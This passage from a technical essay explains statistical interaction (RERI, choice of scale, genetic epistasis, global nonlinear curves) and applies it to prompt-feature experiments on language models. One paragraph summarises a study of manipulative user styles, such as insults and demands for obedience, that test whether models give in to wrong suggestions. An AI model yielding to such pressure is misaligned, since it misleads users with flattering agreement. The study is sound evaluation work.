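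### When averages prove that some individuals need both

An epidemiologist sees each person under only one combination of exposures, so no individual with this pattern can be identified. *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2006) derives conditions on the risks that, when met, prove such people exist.

Take everyone who would fall ill with both exposures. Some of them would also fall ill with A alone, but they can't be more numerous than all the people who would fall ill with A alone. The same limit holds for B. Anyone left over needs both. So such people must exist if

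risk(A, B) − risk(A) − risk(B) > 0

and the left side is the smallest share of the population they can make up. Dividing by the baseline shows that this is the same as RERI > 1. In the invented example the left side is 0.223 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.073, so at least 7.3% of individuals respond to both features together but not to either one alone.

A weaker condition is enough if neither cause ever prevents the outcome in anyone (monotonicity). Only six kinds of individual are then possible. Four contribute nothing to the interaction contrast: those who always respond, those who never do, those who respond exactly when A is present and those who respond exactly when B is present. Individuals who need both causes (AND) contribute +1, and those for whom either is enough (OR) contribute −1. The population's contrast is therefore the share of AND individuals minus the share of OR individuals, so any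 positive contrast (RERI > 0) proves that AND individuals exist. In the example they make up at least 9.3% of the population. They can't exceed 12.3%, because the 10% who respond to A alone don't need both.

Without monotonicity, a positive contrast doesn't prove that anyone needs both exposures to fall ill. Suppose 2% of people fall ill when unexposed, and either exposure protects all of them. The risk is then 0.02 with neither exposure and 0 with one or both. The contrast is 0.02 and RERI is exactly 1, although nobody needs both exposures to fall ill, so the threshold of 1 can't be lowered.

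The pattern so far allows for people who also fall ill with neither exposure. To prove that some people fall ill only when they have both exposures, which Phillips calls compositional epistasis, we must also subtract the baseline risk and still get a positive number. This requires RERI > 2. The invented example meets this condition, since 0.073 − 0.02 = 0.053. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study of diarrhoea that also meets it, with risk ratios of 2.63 for rotavirus, 1.13 for the parasite *Giardia* and 10.72 for both. Its RERI is 7.96, with a confidence interval from 3.13 to 18.92, entirely above 2.

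These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose 10% of a population develops the outcome only when both causes are present, and another 10% develops it when at least one is present. The risk is then 0 with neither cause, 0.10 with either cause alone and 0.20 with both. These risks are additive, even though the causes interact in every person who develops the outcome.

For three causes, VanderWeele and Richardson start with the risk when all three are present and subtract the three risks when just one is missing. A positive result means that some individuals need all three causes. This separates the two earlier cases that shared a three-way contrast of 0.85. When the answer needs all three sentences, the result is 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.75. When any one of them is enough, it is 0.90 − 3 × 0.90 = −1.80. Real data often don't give a positive result. In their bladder cancer example, the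 odds ratio for smokers with two particular gene variants was 6.3, the highest of any group. But the ratios for the three groups that lacked one factor were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.3, which add up to 7.3, so without further assumptions we can't conclude that anyone needed all three.

### Testing the premises on a prompt

The argument requires a yes-or-no outcome. The invented example has one if we record whether the model gives the answer, but not if we record log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol doubt that we can infer anything about mechanism from additive interaction when the outcome is continuous.

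The exposures must also be unrelated to how people would respond to them. In epidemiology this means adjusting for confounders, such as the other hazards of jobs that involve asbestos. In a prompt experiment, the experimenter decides what to mask, so this condition holds by design. Another condition is that one person's exposure must not affect another's outcome. Vaccination can violate it, because vaccinating some people protects their neighbours. Separate runs of a model meet this condition unless the system keeps a memory between them.

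Monotonicity is harder to defend for prompts than for smoking, which presumably never prevents lung cancer. In the example, adding a feature raises the probability every time, but an average can rise even when some individual cases fall. A document that helps with most questions may distract the model on a few. The thresholds of 1 and 2 are therefore safer to use, and the example passes both.

Sampling error is about as large as for the interaction contrast. With 100 runs per prompt, 0.073 is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the experiment would not distinguish it from zero.

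The remaining premise is that each individual has a fixed outcome under every combination of causes. Whether the example meets it depends on what we count as an individual.

### A test item or a sampling seed

One candidate is the test item. Suppose the four probabilities are the shares of 1,000 questions that a model answers correctly, and that it decodes deterministically, always choosing the most probable token. Each question then has a fixed outcome under each mask. Here are three invented collections of questions that all produce the same averages of 2%, 10%, 5% and 22.3%:

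| The model is correct | Collection 1 | Collection 2 | Collection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Whenever A is present | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Whenever B is present | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| If either is present | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Only with both | 93 | 123 | 223 |
| Only with A alone | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Only with B alone | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Only with neither | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 777 | 777 | 607 |

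An epidemiologist sees only one of the four outcomes for each person, so could not tell the collections apart from these averages. A prompt experimenter can run every question under all four masks and fill in the table by counting. Choosing the best version of the prompt for each question would raise the score from 223 to 393 in the third collection, but would gain nothing in the first two, where no question does better with a masked prompt than with the full one.

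An experimenter who can run a deterministic model on every combination of prompt features doesn't need many of the epidemiologist's methods. The experimenter doesn't have to adjust for confounding, assume monotonicity, or infer from a RERI threshold what can be counted directly. Nor is there any need for odds ratios as substitutes for risks, or for case-only studies, which estimate interaction from patients alone by assuming that the two exposures are independent in the population. Generalising to other questions still involves ordinary sampling error, and the experimenter should run some prompts twice to check that decoding is deterministic. The number of runs doubles with each feature, so with long prompts the experimenter sees only a few of each question's outcomes and is partly back in the epidemiologist's position.

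The other candidate is the sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices when a model samples its output. We could run one question with many seeds and measure the share that produce the answer only when both features are present. That share depends on how the software uses the seed. Suppose the answer is one token, and the sampler produces it whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the answer's probability. If each seed gives the same number for every version of the prompt, the seeds that produce the answer only with both features are those whose number is between 0.10 and 0.223, or 12.3% of them. Another sampler might draw a fresh number for each version, and the share is then 0.223 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 19%. The model and its four probabilities are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the sampler. For one question with known probabilities, it makes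 more sense to report the interaction contrast and keep response types for collections of items.

### The objection of Siemiatycki and Thomas

In 1981 the epidemiologists Jack Siemiatycki and Duncan Thomas argued that statistical interaction rarely reveals the underlying biology. In one of their examples, retold by VanderWeele and Knol, a cancer develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure raises only the probability of the first stage, to 2%, and another raises only that of the second, to 5%. The risk of cancer is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both, so RERI is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4. That passes even the strictest threshold, although neither exposure changes what the other does.

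The conclusion that the conditions justify is still true here. Some people would go through the first stage only because of the first exposure, and through the second stage only because of the second exposure, so they need both exposures to develop cancer. If neither exposure ever prevents a stage, these people make up 1% × 4% = 0.04% of the population, which is exactly the interaction contrast. But this doesn't show that the two exposures meet anywhere in the body. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with two gene variants that each stop the production of a different protein. If disease occurs only when both proteins are missing, a person needs both variants to get it, but neither protein is there to interact with the other.

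The terminology has become more cautious as a result. VanderWeele and Robins (2006) used the older term in the title *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*. VanderWeele and Knol prefer "mechanistic interaction", or "sufficient cause interaction" for readers who find "mechanistic" too strong.

Much the same objection applies to prompts. Suppose a coding agent has to find the right file and then edit it correctly, and one instruction helps with the search while another helps with the edit. The two instructions will show synergy in the rate of successful edits even if the model never uses them together. With the ratios from the invented example, two independent steps would give a joint probability of 0.02 × 5 × 2.5 = 0.25, close to the example's 0.223. The example's RERI of 4.65 is therefore no evidence that the model combines A and B internally. If the premises hold, the RERI does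 show that for some items deleting either feature would remove the answer, which may be all someone needs to know to repair a prompt.

### Synergy as information

AI researchers also use "synergy" in a sense from information theory. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that it should be the standard test of whether a system is more than the sum of its parts. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition divides the mutual information between a pair of sources and a target into four parts: what both sources provide (redundancy), what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and what is available only from the two together (synergy). There are only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must add a rule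 for one of them. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual mutual information with the target. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no rule is best for every purpose.

This synergy can disagree with the interaction contrast even in the simplest cases. Suppose an experimenter independently keeps each of two features half the time, and the output is their AND. The features together carry 0.81 bits about the output and each alone carries 0.31, so the common rule gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 of synergy. An OR gives the same figures, although its interaction contrast has the opposite sign. An additive output can also be synergistic. If the output is the number of features present (0, 1 or 2), the contrast is zero, but the pair carries 1.5 bits and each feature alone only 0.5. Synergy then exceeds redundancy by 0.5 bits, whichever rule we choose.

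Mutual information can't measure how much of one particular answer is due to A and B together, because it describes a distribution of inputs and outputs. It changes with the keep rate, and it is zero if every run uses the full prompt, because features that never vary carry no information.

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, apply the decomposition to single sentences. They took 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises, and used a language model to measure how much more probable each claim became with one or both premises in the context. One claim, "keeping our pace higher is important", had a synergy of 2.61 bits per token. For a single claim, synergy minus redundancy equals the interaction contrast of the claim's log-probability. Synergy alone and the interaction contrast can still give different impressions of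 the same essays. The average synergy was positive, at 0.32 bits per token, but the average redundancy was 0.63, so the average interaction contrast was negative. On the log-probability scale, the joint effect of two premises was therefore smaller, on average, than the sum of their separate effects.

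## The choice between additive, multiplicative and log-odds scales

The interaction contrast adds up separate effects, so its value depends on whether we express an effect as a difference in probability, a ratio or a difference in log-odds. In the invented example, where the full prompt gives 0.223, each choice leads to a different prediction:

| Scale | Effect of A | Effect of B | Predicted for both | Interaction |
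|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.08 | +0.03 | 0.130 | positive (+0.093) |
| Ratio | ×5 | ×2.5 | 0.250 | negative (0.89 of the prediction) |
| Log-odds | +1.69 | +0.95 | 0.223 | none |

The same four numbers can therefore be classed as synergy, redundancy or no interaction, depending on the scale. The classification also depends on the scale in the real data on smoking and asbestos. The joint risk was three times what additivity predicts, but the joint risk ratio was 40.91, which is 0.78 of the 52.6 obtained by multiplying the separate ratios of 8.64 and 6.09, as VanderWeele and Knol point out. With odds ratios, the corresponding figure is 0.80.

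### Why effects cannot both add and multiply

Let v be a probability above zero and C the interaction contrast on the probability scale. Expanding the brackets confirms that

v(A, B) v(∅) − v(A) v(B) = v(∅) C − [v(A) − v(∅)] [v(B) − v(∅)]

The left side is zero when the effects multiply exactly. If they also add exactly, C is zero, so the last term must be zero too, which happens only if A or B has no effect on its own. So if both features have an effect, they must interact on the additive or multiplicative scale, or both. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that an interaction "on some scale" is uninteresting, since it shows only that both causes have an effect.

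The formula also shows when the two interactions have opposite signs. If both features raise the probability, C is positive and the ratio interaction is negative whenever the joint probability lies between the additive and multiplicative predictions, here 0.13 and 0.25.

Two features can be additive on both the probability and log-odds scales in the special case where the output's probabilities with neither feature and with both add up to 1. For example, this happens when the probability is 0.3 with neither feature, 0.5 with either one alone and 0.7 with both.

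### Interactions that no change of scale removes

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 data points, simulated so that the effects are additive on the logarithm of the outcome. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm (−0.018, with a standard error of 0.031).

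An increasing transformation can change the gaps between values but not their order. With two features, some such transformation will remove the interaction if each feature moves the output in the same direction whether or not the other is present. None will if a feature raises the output in one context and lowers it in the other, which statisticians call a crossover or qualitative interaction. The fluorescent protein mutation that dimmed one version of the protein and brightened another is an example. VanderWeele and Knol describe another from a breast cancer trial, in which women under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better with it.

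The pure AND and OR cases also fail the test, because a feature that has an effect in one context has none in the other, and no increasing transformation can turn a zero difference into a nonzero one. A measured AND is rarely so exact. If A alone and B alone each raise the probability from 0.020 to 0.021, a transformation could in principle remove the interaction, but only by greatly stretching that gap of 0.001. *Interpretation of interaction* similarly notes that taking the cube root of an outcome might remove an interaction, but the result is hard to interpret unless the outcome was a volume.

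For removable interactions, then, the experimenter needs a reason to prefer one scale. The psychologist Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, such as memory, so the experimenter must say how the two are related. (Researchers can also try to estimate the scale from the data, and *The monotonic linear model* (2024) offers a test for removable interactions.)

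### Differences in probability

The argument for using plain differences is that they show where a limited resource will do the most good. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. Giving all the doses to the first group cures three more people, and giving them to the second cures five more. The ratio of cure rates is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), so choosing by ratio would send the doses to the wrong group. The same arithmetic applies to a team that can retrieve an extra document for only 100 questions. The argument assumes that each additional correct answer is worth the same and that the groups will keep the baselines measured in the experiment.

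The main objection to the additive scale is that probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If each of two features alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, additivity predicts 1.3 for both together. The actual probability can't exceed 1, so an experimenter will find redundancy however the model uses the features. Interactions measured near 0 or 1 may therefore depend more on the scale than on the prompt.

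### Ratios

Ratios are useful when they stay roughly constant across baselines, because a single number then describes many settings. Some evidence from medicine suggests that ratios vary less than differences. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier trials), in which effects varied significantly between trials in 59 when measured as risk differences and in 44 when measured as odds ratios. They caution that the tests may have had less power on the odds-ratio scale. Ratios also suit tasks made of independent steps, such as finding a file and then editing it, because the probabilities of success multiply.

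A constant risk ratio can hide a large difference in absolute risk. Women who carry the factor V Leiden mutation have about seven times the baseline risk of a blood clot, and oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in carriers and non-carriers. There is therefore almost no interaction on the ratio scale. But because carriers start from a higher risk, the same ratio means many more clots among them, and a doctor who concluded that the mutation doesn't matter when prescribing contraceptives would be making a serious mistake.

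A second weakness of ratios is that the result depends on whether we count successes or failures. In the invented example, the probability that the answer appears is 0.89 times the multiplicative prediction. The probability that it doesn't appear is 0.98 with neither feature, 0.90 with A, 0.95 with B and 0.777 with both. The multiplicative prediction for both is 0.90 × 0.95/0.98 = 0.872, and 0.777 is also 0.89 times that. Both the answer and its absence are therefore less likely than predicted, which can't be a useful description of how the features combine. On the probability and log-odds scales, switching from successes to failures only reverses the sign of the interaction.

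Fernandez-de-Cossio, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and Perera-Negrin (2020), in *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions*, argue for multiplying the probabilities of no effect. If A, B and the background can each produce the outcome through a separate, independent pathway, the outcome is absent only when all three pathways fail, so their failure probabilities multiply. In the example, this rule predicts 1 − 0.872 = 0.128 for the full prompt, almost the same as the additive prediction. The rule is a reasonable null model for two documents that each give the language model an independent chance of finding the answer, but not for two instructions that help with successive steps.

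### Log-odds and the softmax

The argument for log-odds comes from how a language model produces a token. The network computes a score z for every token it could produce next. Its last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. For any two tokens i and j, this gives

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

If there are only two possible answers, the log-odds of one of them is the difference between their scores. Two features that each add a fixed amount to that difference are exactly additive on the log-odds scale, but will usually appear to interact on the probability scale. An additive model on the log-odds scale also never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1.

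The softmax alone does not justify the log-odds scale, because it does not guarantee that features add to the scores. The scores come from many layers of nonlinear computation, in which features can interact. Even when effects on the scores are additive, effects on log-odds may not be if there are more than two answers. Suppose a question has three options, all with a score of 0. Document A lowers the score of one wrong option by 3, and document B lowers the other by 3. The probability of the right option is 0.33 with neither document, 0.49 with either one and 0.91 with both. The interaction contrast on log-odds is 1.71, even though the documents' effects on every score are additive. Comparing the right option with one particular wrong option avoids this problem.

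Averaging over questions can also create an apparent interaction in log-odds. Suppose half the questions start at log-odds of 0 and the other half at −6, and each of two features adds 2 on every question, so the features don't interact on any single question. The average probability is 0.251 with neither feature, 0.449 with either one alone and 0.551 with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives an interaction contrast of −0.48. The softmax argument for using log-odds is therefore stronger for one token on one prompt than for a benchmark score.

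Log-odds also give similar weight to changes whose practical effects differ greatly. Raising an output's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts almost the same as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, but only the second change is likely to affect what a user sees.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures. In a survey they cite of 75 epidemiological studies, 61% assessed interaction or effect modification, but only one study gave an additive measure. They suspect researchers favor the multiplicative measure for convenience, since standard software prints it. Reporting the outputs for all four combinations of two prompt parts being present or absent is even better, since readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

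### Null models for double mutants

Geneticists face the same choice when they decide how fast a double mutant should grow if its mutations don't interact. *Defining genetic interaction* (Mani, St.Onge and colleagues, 2008) compared four null models that researchers had used for yeast. The table gives each model's prediction for two mutations that individually reduce growth to 0.8 and 0.7 of the wild-type rate.

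| Null model | Predicted growth of the double mutant | For 0.8 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of Wₓ and Wᵧ | 0.70 |
| Product | WₓWᵧ | 0.56 |
| Log | log₂[(2^Wₓ − 1)(2^Wᵧ − 1) + 1] | 0.55 |
| Additive | Wₓ + Wᵧ − 1 | 0.50 |

The last three models all multiply, but each uses a different measure of fitness. The product model multiplies growth rates, the log model multiplies numbers of progeny, and the additive model multiplies population sizes. Because populations grow exponentially, multiplying their sizes amounts to adding their growth rates. Whether a model is additive or multiplicative therefore depends partly on what the experimenter measured.

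Mani and colleagues reasoned that most pairs of genes have unrelated functions, so a good null model should yield few interactions. Across 296 pairs of harmful mutations, the choice of model made little difference when both mutations were mild. The minimum model fitted worst when both were moderate and best when at least one was severe. In a second dataset, however, the product and log models fitted better for pairs with a severe mutation, and the team suspected that extra mutations had distorted the first dataset. The product and log models never differed by more than 0.02.

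The minimum model also missed interactions between related genes. It classified 12 pairs as non-interacting that the product or additive model classified as interacting, and 10 of those 12 shared a specific function, compared with 35 of all 323 pairs tested. At the time, 52% of the 13,901 yeast interactions of this kind in a major database came only from studies that used the minimum model. The additive model predicted negative growth for 35 pairs of severe mutations, but all 35 double mutants grew.

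The choice of scale still matters with more data. Fernandez-de-Cossio and colleagues applied the product and additive models to a later yeast dataset, and the results differed for more than 44% of the pairs classified as interacting under at least one model.

In *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models*, Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim (2025) tested three of the models on a much larger yeast collection and then asked why the product model works. For pairs whose fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median error was −0.8% for the product model, −16.8% for the minimum model and 9.8% for the additive model. The middle half of the errors spanned 8 to 10 percentage points.

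Their explanation starts from a simple model of a cell that divides its protein between metabolism, which makes building blocks, and translation, which assembles them into new protein. Growth is fastest when the two keep pace, so the cell moves protein to whichever is slower. The growth rate λ then depends on the two capacities, κₙ for metabolism and κₜ for translation:

λ = 1/(1/κₜ + 1/κₙ)

If one mutation lowers κₜ and the other lowers κₙ, the reciprocals of growth add up: 1/Wₓᵧ = 1/Wₓ + 1/Wᵧ − 1. This rearranges to

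Wₓᵧ = WₓWᵧ/[1 − (1 − Wₓ)(1 − Wᵧ)]

For 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.596, which is closer to the product (0.56) than to the minimum or the sum. The product rule is therefore an approximation here, and a good one when at least one defect is mild. If the cell could not reallocate its protein, the minimum model would hold instead. A more detailed model, in which mutations could change nine parameters, also followed the product rule for many pairs. Neither model supports the product rule for beneficial mutations.

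A null model for prompts would need the same kind of support, either from data on many unrelated pairs of features or from an account of how the language model combines features. An experimenter who uses such data to choose a scale on which interactions are rare can't then present their rarity as a discovery.

### A formula that mixes two scales

Many geneticists who chose the product model measured departures from it by subtraction, calculating fᵢⱼ − fᵢfⱼ for a pair, where f is fitness relative to a wild type of 1. The ratio fᵢⱼ/(fᵢfⱼ) would be a consistent multiplicative measure. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, call the subtraction formula chimeric because it measures departures from a multiplicative model on an additive scale. For pairs, this affects the size of the interaction but not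 its sign, because the difference is positive exactly when the ratio exceeds 1.

For triples it can change the sign. The chimeric formula takes the product of the three single fitnesses, adds each pair's difference multiplied by the fitness of the third mutant, and subtracts the total from the observed fitness. The multiplicative measure is

fᵢⱼₖ fᵢ fⱼ fₖ/(fᵢⱼ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ)

Suppose each single mutant has a fitness of 0.8, each double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.21. Each pair's difference is 0.5 − 0.8² = −0.14, so the chimeric formula gives an expected fitness of 0.8³ − 3 × 0.14 × 0.8 = 0.176 for the triple mutant. The observed 0.21 is higher, so the interaction is positive by this formula. The multiplicative formula gives an expected fitness of 0.5³/0.8³ = 0.244, which makes the interaction negative.

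Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 three-gene interactions in yeast and report that 12% changed sign, counting "ambiguous" (values near zero) as a third sign. Of the 942 triples that changed, 932 moved into or out of the ambiguous category, 10 went from positive to negative, and none went from negative to positive. The recalculation still improved the results. The genes in the 476 negative interactions it added were unusually likely to be active together and to have proteins that share interaction partners. The 91 negative interactions it removed showed no such tendency.

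The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. An experimenter might predict a probability from log-odds and then report the gap between the prediction and the result in percentage points. This is harmless for a single comparison, as it is for pairs, but subtracting such gaps from one another to isolate a three-way interaction would mix the scales.

### Format, persona and urgency in code prompts

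Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested how three parts of a prompt combine when a model writes Python. Each had three versions:

- output format: free-form, JSON or XML
- persona: none, a generic developer or a senior expert
- urgency: none, a request for care, or an emergency that threatens the user's job

The study tested all 27 combinations on 164 problems with five OpenAI models and scored each combination by the share of problems solved. For the eight combinations that used all three parts, it added the parts' separate effects to the baseline and compared the sum with the actual score. GPT-4o-mini scored below the sum in all eight. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, for JSON with the expert persona and moderate urgency, where the sum was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%.

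Scores this high could be limited by the 100% ceiling, so the predictions are worth repeating on the log-odds scale. GPT-4o-mini's separate scores can be calculated from the published predictions: 73.8% for the bare prompt, 79.3% with JSON, 81.1% with XML, 70.1% with the generic persona, 71.3% with the expert persona, 82.3% with moderate urgency and 82.9% with extreme urgency. For GPT-4o, the published figures give only the sum of the format and persona effects. GPT-4o's highest and lowest scores imply that a persona alone changes the result by at most 1.8 points, and the table assumes no change. Any other value in that range would move its log-odds gaps by less than half a point.

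| Gap in points | GPT-4o-mini, additive | GPT-4o-mini, log-odds | GPT-4o, additive | GPT-4o, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, expert, moderate | −12.2 | −11.7 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| JSON, generic, moderate | −11.0 | −10.9 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| JSON, expert, extreme | −10.4 | −9.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| JSON, generic, extreme | −9.1 | −9.0 | −3.7 | −4.2 |
| XML, expert, moderate | −7.9 | −7.0 | −6.7 | −4.2 |
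| XML, generic, moderate | −4.3 | −3.8 | −8.5 | −6.1 |
| XML, expert, extreme | −3.0 | −2.0 | −6.7 | −5.0 |
| XML, generic, extreme | −3.0 | −2.5 | −7.3 | −5.6 |
| Average | −7.6 | −7.1 | −4.2 | −3.5 |

GPT-4o-mini's gaps hardly change, so the ceiling doesn't explain them. GPT-4o's XML gaps shrink by about a quarter, because the additive prediction reached 94.5% but the model never scored above 87.8%.

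Jadhav and colleagues call these gaps three-way interactions, but each gap also includes the pairwise interactions, which a three-way contrast would subtract. The published averages are enough to calculate the average three-way contrast for GPT-4o-mini. The nine conditions without a persona average 79.5%, and five of those scores are known, so the other four, which combine a format with urgency, must average 79.0%. Additivity predicts 89.0% for those four, so the average contrast between format and urgency is −10.0 points. The same calculation gives about +1.3 for format and persona and +1.0 for persona and urgency. The three pairwise contrasts sum to −7.7, close to the average gap of −7.6, so the average three-way contrast is about zero.

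Jadhav and colleagues describe a "super-additive degradation" when constraints pile up. But GPT-4o-mini averages 80.2% with a format alone, 82.6% with urgency alone and 79.0% with both. Each helps on its own, and adding the second brings no further gain. This is redundancy, close to the OR case, and it appears with only two of the three parts. The team translates the 12.2-point gap into about 20 additional failures relative to the additive prediction. Compared with the bare prompt, the combination solved one problem fewer, 120 instead of 121.

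The eight gaps are also not fully independent. Every prediction is the sum of three single-part scores minus twice the baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts all eight. If GPT-4o-mini had solved six more problems with the bare prompt, every prediction would fall by 12, and the average gap of 12.5 problems would almost disappear. The low baseline does not seem to be due to chance, though, because the two prompts that added only a persona scored even lower.

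The significance tests compare pairs of conditions, so they don't establish whether the parts interact. One compares GPT-4o-mini's best single-part prompt with its worst three-part prompt, 82.9% against 73.2% (p = 0.004). This shows that the two prompts differ, but they could differ even if all the effects were additive, and picking the extremes makes a difference easier to find. A comparison of JSON alone with the same three-part prompt gave p = 0.076. Calculating the gap separately for each problem and testing whether its average differs from zero would test the interaction itself.

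The effect may also have faded. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024. The two GPT-4.1 models, from 2025, scored 87.2% and 89.6% on the bare prompt and had average gaps of +1.7 and +1.3 points. The team attributes this to the models' training in following instructions, but their high starting scores also left less room for any part of the prompt to help. The fifth model, o3-mini, also from 2025, scored 59.8% on the bare prompt and between 77% and 92% on every other prompt, so the team left it out of the interaction analysis.

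Another factorial study, *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026), used log-odds from the start. It combined two system instructions, one favouring truth and one favouring agreement with the user, with four manipulative styles such as insults and demands for obedience. It used logistic regression, which treats effects as additive on log-odds, to predict whether each answer was correct and whether the model gave in to a wrong suggestion. The regression includes interactions between the system instructions and each style, but none between styles, so it can't show whether insults work better alongside demands for obedience. Its coefficients are on a different scale from the gaps in the coding study, so comparing their sizes would require the scores for every condition in both studies.

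## Interactions produced by a single nonlinear curve

An experimenter who converts probabilities to log-odds is assuming a particular curve between the model's output and some quantity in which effects add up. Geneticists often can't assume the curve in advance, so they estimate it from the data. They use the name global epistasis for the case where each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden quantity, and one curve turns that quantity into the measurement. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives the standard model, which for mutations that are either present or absent is

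φ = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + …  and  F = g(φ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if mutation i is present and 0 if absent, θᵢ is the amount the mutation adds, φ is the hidden quantity, g is the curve and F is the measurement. Specific epistasis is any interaction between particular mutations that remains in φ.

The invented two-feature example is a pure case of global epistasis, because its effects add exactly on the log-odds scale. The interaction contrast of 0.093 on the probability scale therefore comes entirely from the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into probabilities. This curve is S-shaped, so the sign of the contrast depends on where the prompt's log-odds fall on it. Two features that both raise the probability show synergy near the bottom of the curve, where it bends upwards, and redundancy near the top, where it flattens.

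### Many interactions from one curve

With more features, a curve produces interactions of every order. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, demonstrate this with the saturating curve

F = (1 + K)φ/(1 + Kφ)

where a larger K means a stronger bend. Suppose K is 2 and each of five features adds 0.2 to φ. As the number of features in the prompt goes from none to five, the output rises through 0, 0.429, 0.667, 0.818, 0.923 and 1. An experimenter who knows nothing of the curve and calculates every coefficient would get these results:

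| Order | Groups of this size | Contrast from the empty prompt | Average contrast | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.429 | 0.174 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.190 | −0.077 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.104 | 0.051 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 5 | −0.064 | −0.043 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.043 | under 0.01% |

None of the 26 interactions here involves anything particular to the features in it. All 26 disappear if the experimenter inverts the curve with φ = F/(3 − 2F). Sailer and Harms ran the same kind of test with five mutations of unequal effect and found spurious interactions up to the fourth order. They call such interactions mathematically valid but deceptive, because a reader will take a four-way coefficient to mean that those four mutations do something together.

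The amount of interaction depends on the size of the effects as well as the shape of the curve. If each feature added 0.02 to φ instead of 0.2, single effects would account for 99.7% of the variance under the same curve, because a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

A single nonlinear curve leaves a recognisable pattern in the interactions. Suppose three features add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to φ. Their separate effects on the output are 0.250, 0.429 and 0.563. The contrasts for the three pairs are −0.116, −0.146 and −0.241, while the products of the separate effects are 0.107, 0.141 and 0.241. Each contrast is close to the negative of the corresponding product, so the separate effects nearly determine the interactions. There is no reason to expect this pattern from interactions specific to particular pairs. In the arithmetic prompts of Lauziere and colleagues, the positive interactions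 between wrong sums may come from a curve that levels off near zero, rather than from anything specific to those pairs.

### Fitting the curve first

Sailer and Harms use a plot to separate epistasis caused by a nonlinear scale from epistasis caused by specific interactions between mutations. For each variant, they add up the average effects of its mutations and plot the measured value against that sum. A nonlinear scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter individual points around it. They fit a power curve to the points, use it to convert the measurements to a scale on which effects should add, and calculate the interactions on that scale. In one simulation with both a nonlinear scale and specific interactions, the recovered coefficients matched the true ones with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.24 without the correction.

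Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven real datasets, most of which covered all combinations of five or six mutations. Five showed a nonlinear scale. The combined effect of mutations was less than the sum of their separate effects in three of those five, and greater in the other two. After the correction, all seven datasets still had significant interactions among three or more mutations. These interactions accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%. Sailer and Harms chose these datasets because other researchers had already reported high-order epistasis in each of them, so the average is weak evidence about genes in general.

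Park and colleagues fit the curve and the effects together. Theirs is an S-shape with two adjustable parameters, the lowest value L and the highest value U that the experiment can register:

F = L + (U − L)/(1 + e^(−φ))

They object that the two-step method estimates the single effects as if there were no curve, then uses those estimates to find the curve. Reversing the curve also magnifies measurement error where the curve is flat. In the five-feature example, the same error in F produces an error in φ nine times as large at the top of the curve as at the bottom. A power curve bends only one way, so it can't represent a measurement with both a floor and a ceiling.

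Most of the simplicity that Park and colleagues found in proteins depends on this curve. A model with only single effects had a median R² of 0.59 across their 20 datasets without the curve and 0.92 with it. The improvement was greatest where many variants were at the floor or the ceiling, so they conclude that these limits are the main source of global epistasis.

*Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect spurious interactions. It proves an uncertainty principle under which a function can't be concentrated both in a few variants and in a few coefficients. A curve that flattens most outputs and leaves a few standing out must therefore spread the function over many interactions. To avoid this, the paper trains a model on which of two variants scores higher, since an increasing curve doesn't change their order.

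### The same data as a curve or as specific interactions

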